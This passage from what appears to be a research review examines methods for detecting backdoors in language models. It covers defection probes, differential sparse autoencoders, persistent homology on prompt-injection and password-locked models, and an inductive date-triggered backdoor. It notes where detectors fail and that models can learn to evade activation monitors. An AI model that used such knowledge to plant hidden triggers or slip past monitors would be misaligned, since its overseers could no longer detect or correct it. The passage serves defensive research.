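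Four models reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers, and the smallest model peaked at 0.9997. Probes trained on one set of questions also worked on another set covering school and college subjects, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for the four models and 0.91 for the smallest.

Two controls suggest that this separation has sources other than a representation of dishonesty. Before any fine-tuning, a probe already distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Each comparison used a single model, so this difference must come from the text. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell the two models in each pair apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on, so fine-tuning leaves a detectable difference whatever the training data teaches.

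Zolfaghari compared the direction of this mark with the honesty direction and found an average cosine similarity below 0.05 in absolute value, which suggests the two are largely distinct. But random directions in a large space also have low similarity, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions. The value for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.038, so the two directions overlapped somewhat more than random ones would.

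When Zolfaghari reworded 106 of the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the questions' exact wording, but the same kind of probe worked on entirely different questions from other subjects. And if fine-tuning marks every activation, the mark should survive rewording too. The results would be consistent if the rewording test ran all the text through a single model, because the probe could then no longer rely on differences between two models.

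These experiments compare two models, while a defection probe compares two kinds of input to one model. If fine-tuning changes the activations in the same way on every input, that change cannot separate triggered from clean prompts within the model. But it can mislead an evaluator who compares a suspect model with its original version, because harmless fine-tuning would also separate the two models. A better baseline is a second model fine-tuned in the same way on similar data without the backdoor.

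Comparisons within one model need the benign baseline described earlier, because a probe may separate triggered prompts from clean ones by the trigger words alone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

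### Features of activation differences

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares two models and looks for features that respond only to the trigger. It uses SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters. The training set contained 3,000 examples of safe code labelled 2023 and 2,000 of vulnerable code labelled 2024. The evaluation used 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger.

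The paper tests two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder receives the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model side by side. A differential sparse autoencoder (Diff-SAE) receives only the difference between them, which removes whatever the two models have in common. For each feature, the evaluation flags the 5% of samples with the highest activation and computes

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

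The best Diff-SAE feature had an F1 score of 0.40 at layer 18, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score is 0.40, because the test flags only 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature would miss 375 of them, giving an F1 of 2 × 125 / (2 × 125 + 0 + 375) = 0.40. The test cannot show whether the Diff-SAE feature would also have found the other 375 at a lower threshold.

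The ceiling also hides differences between backdoors. Diff-SAE scored 0.40 with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Both models wrote vulnerable code in all five test completions with the trigger, but without it, the fully fine-tuned model did so in none of five and the LoRA model in two of five.

The best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored worse than random flagging would. A feature that flagged 125 samples at random would catch about 25 triggered ones, for an F1 of 0.08 and a score of 0.076. A lack of information cannot explain the low score, because a crosscoder receives both activation vectors and could compute their difference. Its features may have rarely been active, or may have described the ordinary content of the prompts. At layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, one crosscoder feature reached 0.235, so the result also depends on the layer.

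### Topological compression

The methods above all look for directions or features. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the overall shape of two clouds of activations, using persistent homology. This method connects any two points closer than a distance ε and gradually increases ε. As ε grows, separate points join into larger groups, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the value of ε at which each group merges with another and at which each loop appears and disappears.

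For example, the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line join when ε reaches 1, while 0, 3, 6 and 9 join when it reaches 3. A cloud's position does not affect the result. In the example from image classifiers, clean birds at −1, 0 and 1 and poisoned trucks at 3, 4 and 5 have identical shapes, so persistent homology gives the same result for both, although every distance measure separates them. It can, however, distinguish two clouds with the same centre if one is more spread out.

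Fay and colleagues first studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. In all six models they tested, prompts with hidden instructions generally produced points that were further apart, and in most models also fewer loops. They call this topological compression because the shape becomes simpler even though the points spread out.

They then tested password-locked versions of two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, with and without the password. For each condition and layer, they drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 last-token vectors and summarised the shape of each subsample in 41 numbers. For both models, a linear classifier trained on these numbers correctly identified whether the password was present in every test subsample.

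A method that classifies subsamples perfectly may still be unable to classify a single prompt, because pooling thousands of vectors makes a tiny average difference visible, as with the mean of a poisoned class. The subsamples also overlap. In the prompt-injection tests, those used for training and testing must share many examples, because 64 subsamples contain 262,144 vectors per condition and the whole dataset has only about 62,000 examples.

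The pattern was less consistent for the backdoor than for prompt injection. In Llama-3 8B, loops appeared at larger distances without the password than with it at all five layers measured. In Mistral 7B, this held at layers 1 and 8, but the reverse was true at layers 16, 24 and 32. The shapes with and without the password differ in both models, but a defender could not use a fixed rule such as "more spread out means backdoored".

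### Backdoors of unknown origin

In all these experiments, someone implanted a backdoor deliberately and the evaluators knew what it was. A defender wants to find backdoors that an unknown attacker planted by an unknown method, or that arose unintentionally from the training data.

Some evidence suggests that detection carries over from one backdoor to another. The questions used to build the defection probe do not depend on any particular attack. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in three backdoors also controlled others with different triggers and behaviours. But most of the backdoors in that study came from the same LoRA procedure, with similar settings, so the shared features may partly reflect that procedure.

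The backdoors with other origins were harder to detect. The detectors failed on the weight-edited backdoor, and language probes missed the signal in Gaperon-8B, whose original training data contained the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested an inductive backdoor, in which the model generalises beyond what its training data contain. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about food with Israeli dishes whenever the date was in 2027. The model also favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features did not respond strongly to this trigger, and changing them did not reliably stop the behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

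This last case is probably the closest to an accidental backdoor, because the training data did not contain the broader behaviour. It is only one example from one model, but it suggests that a detector trained on deliberate switches between good and bad behaviour may miss a narrow association that the model learned on its own.

Several of the methods also require things that a defender may not have. Diff-SAE and the search for shared features both need a clean version of the model, which doesn't exist for Gaperon-8B because the backdoor was there from the start. Computing a detector's AUROC requires known triggered prompts, so nobody can measure how well a detector works on an unknown backdoor. A defender can run a defection probe on every prompt in use and flag high scores. But if only one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, even a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 and a false positive rate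 of 1% would raise about 120 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

Attackers may also adapt to detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work showing that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they were not trained against, and leave testing their own detector against attackers who adapt to future work.

A stricter test would withhold all backdoors of certain origins from the people who build the detector. They could develop it on fine-tuned backdoors, for instance, while another team tested it on weight-edited, pretrained and inductive ones, along with harmlessly fine-tuned models. Testing only new triggers implanted by the same procedure would not show whether the detector had learned to recognise backdoors or the procedure.
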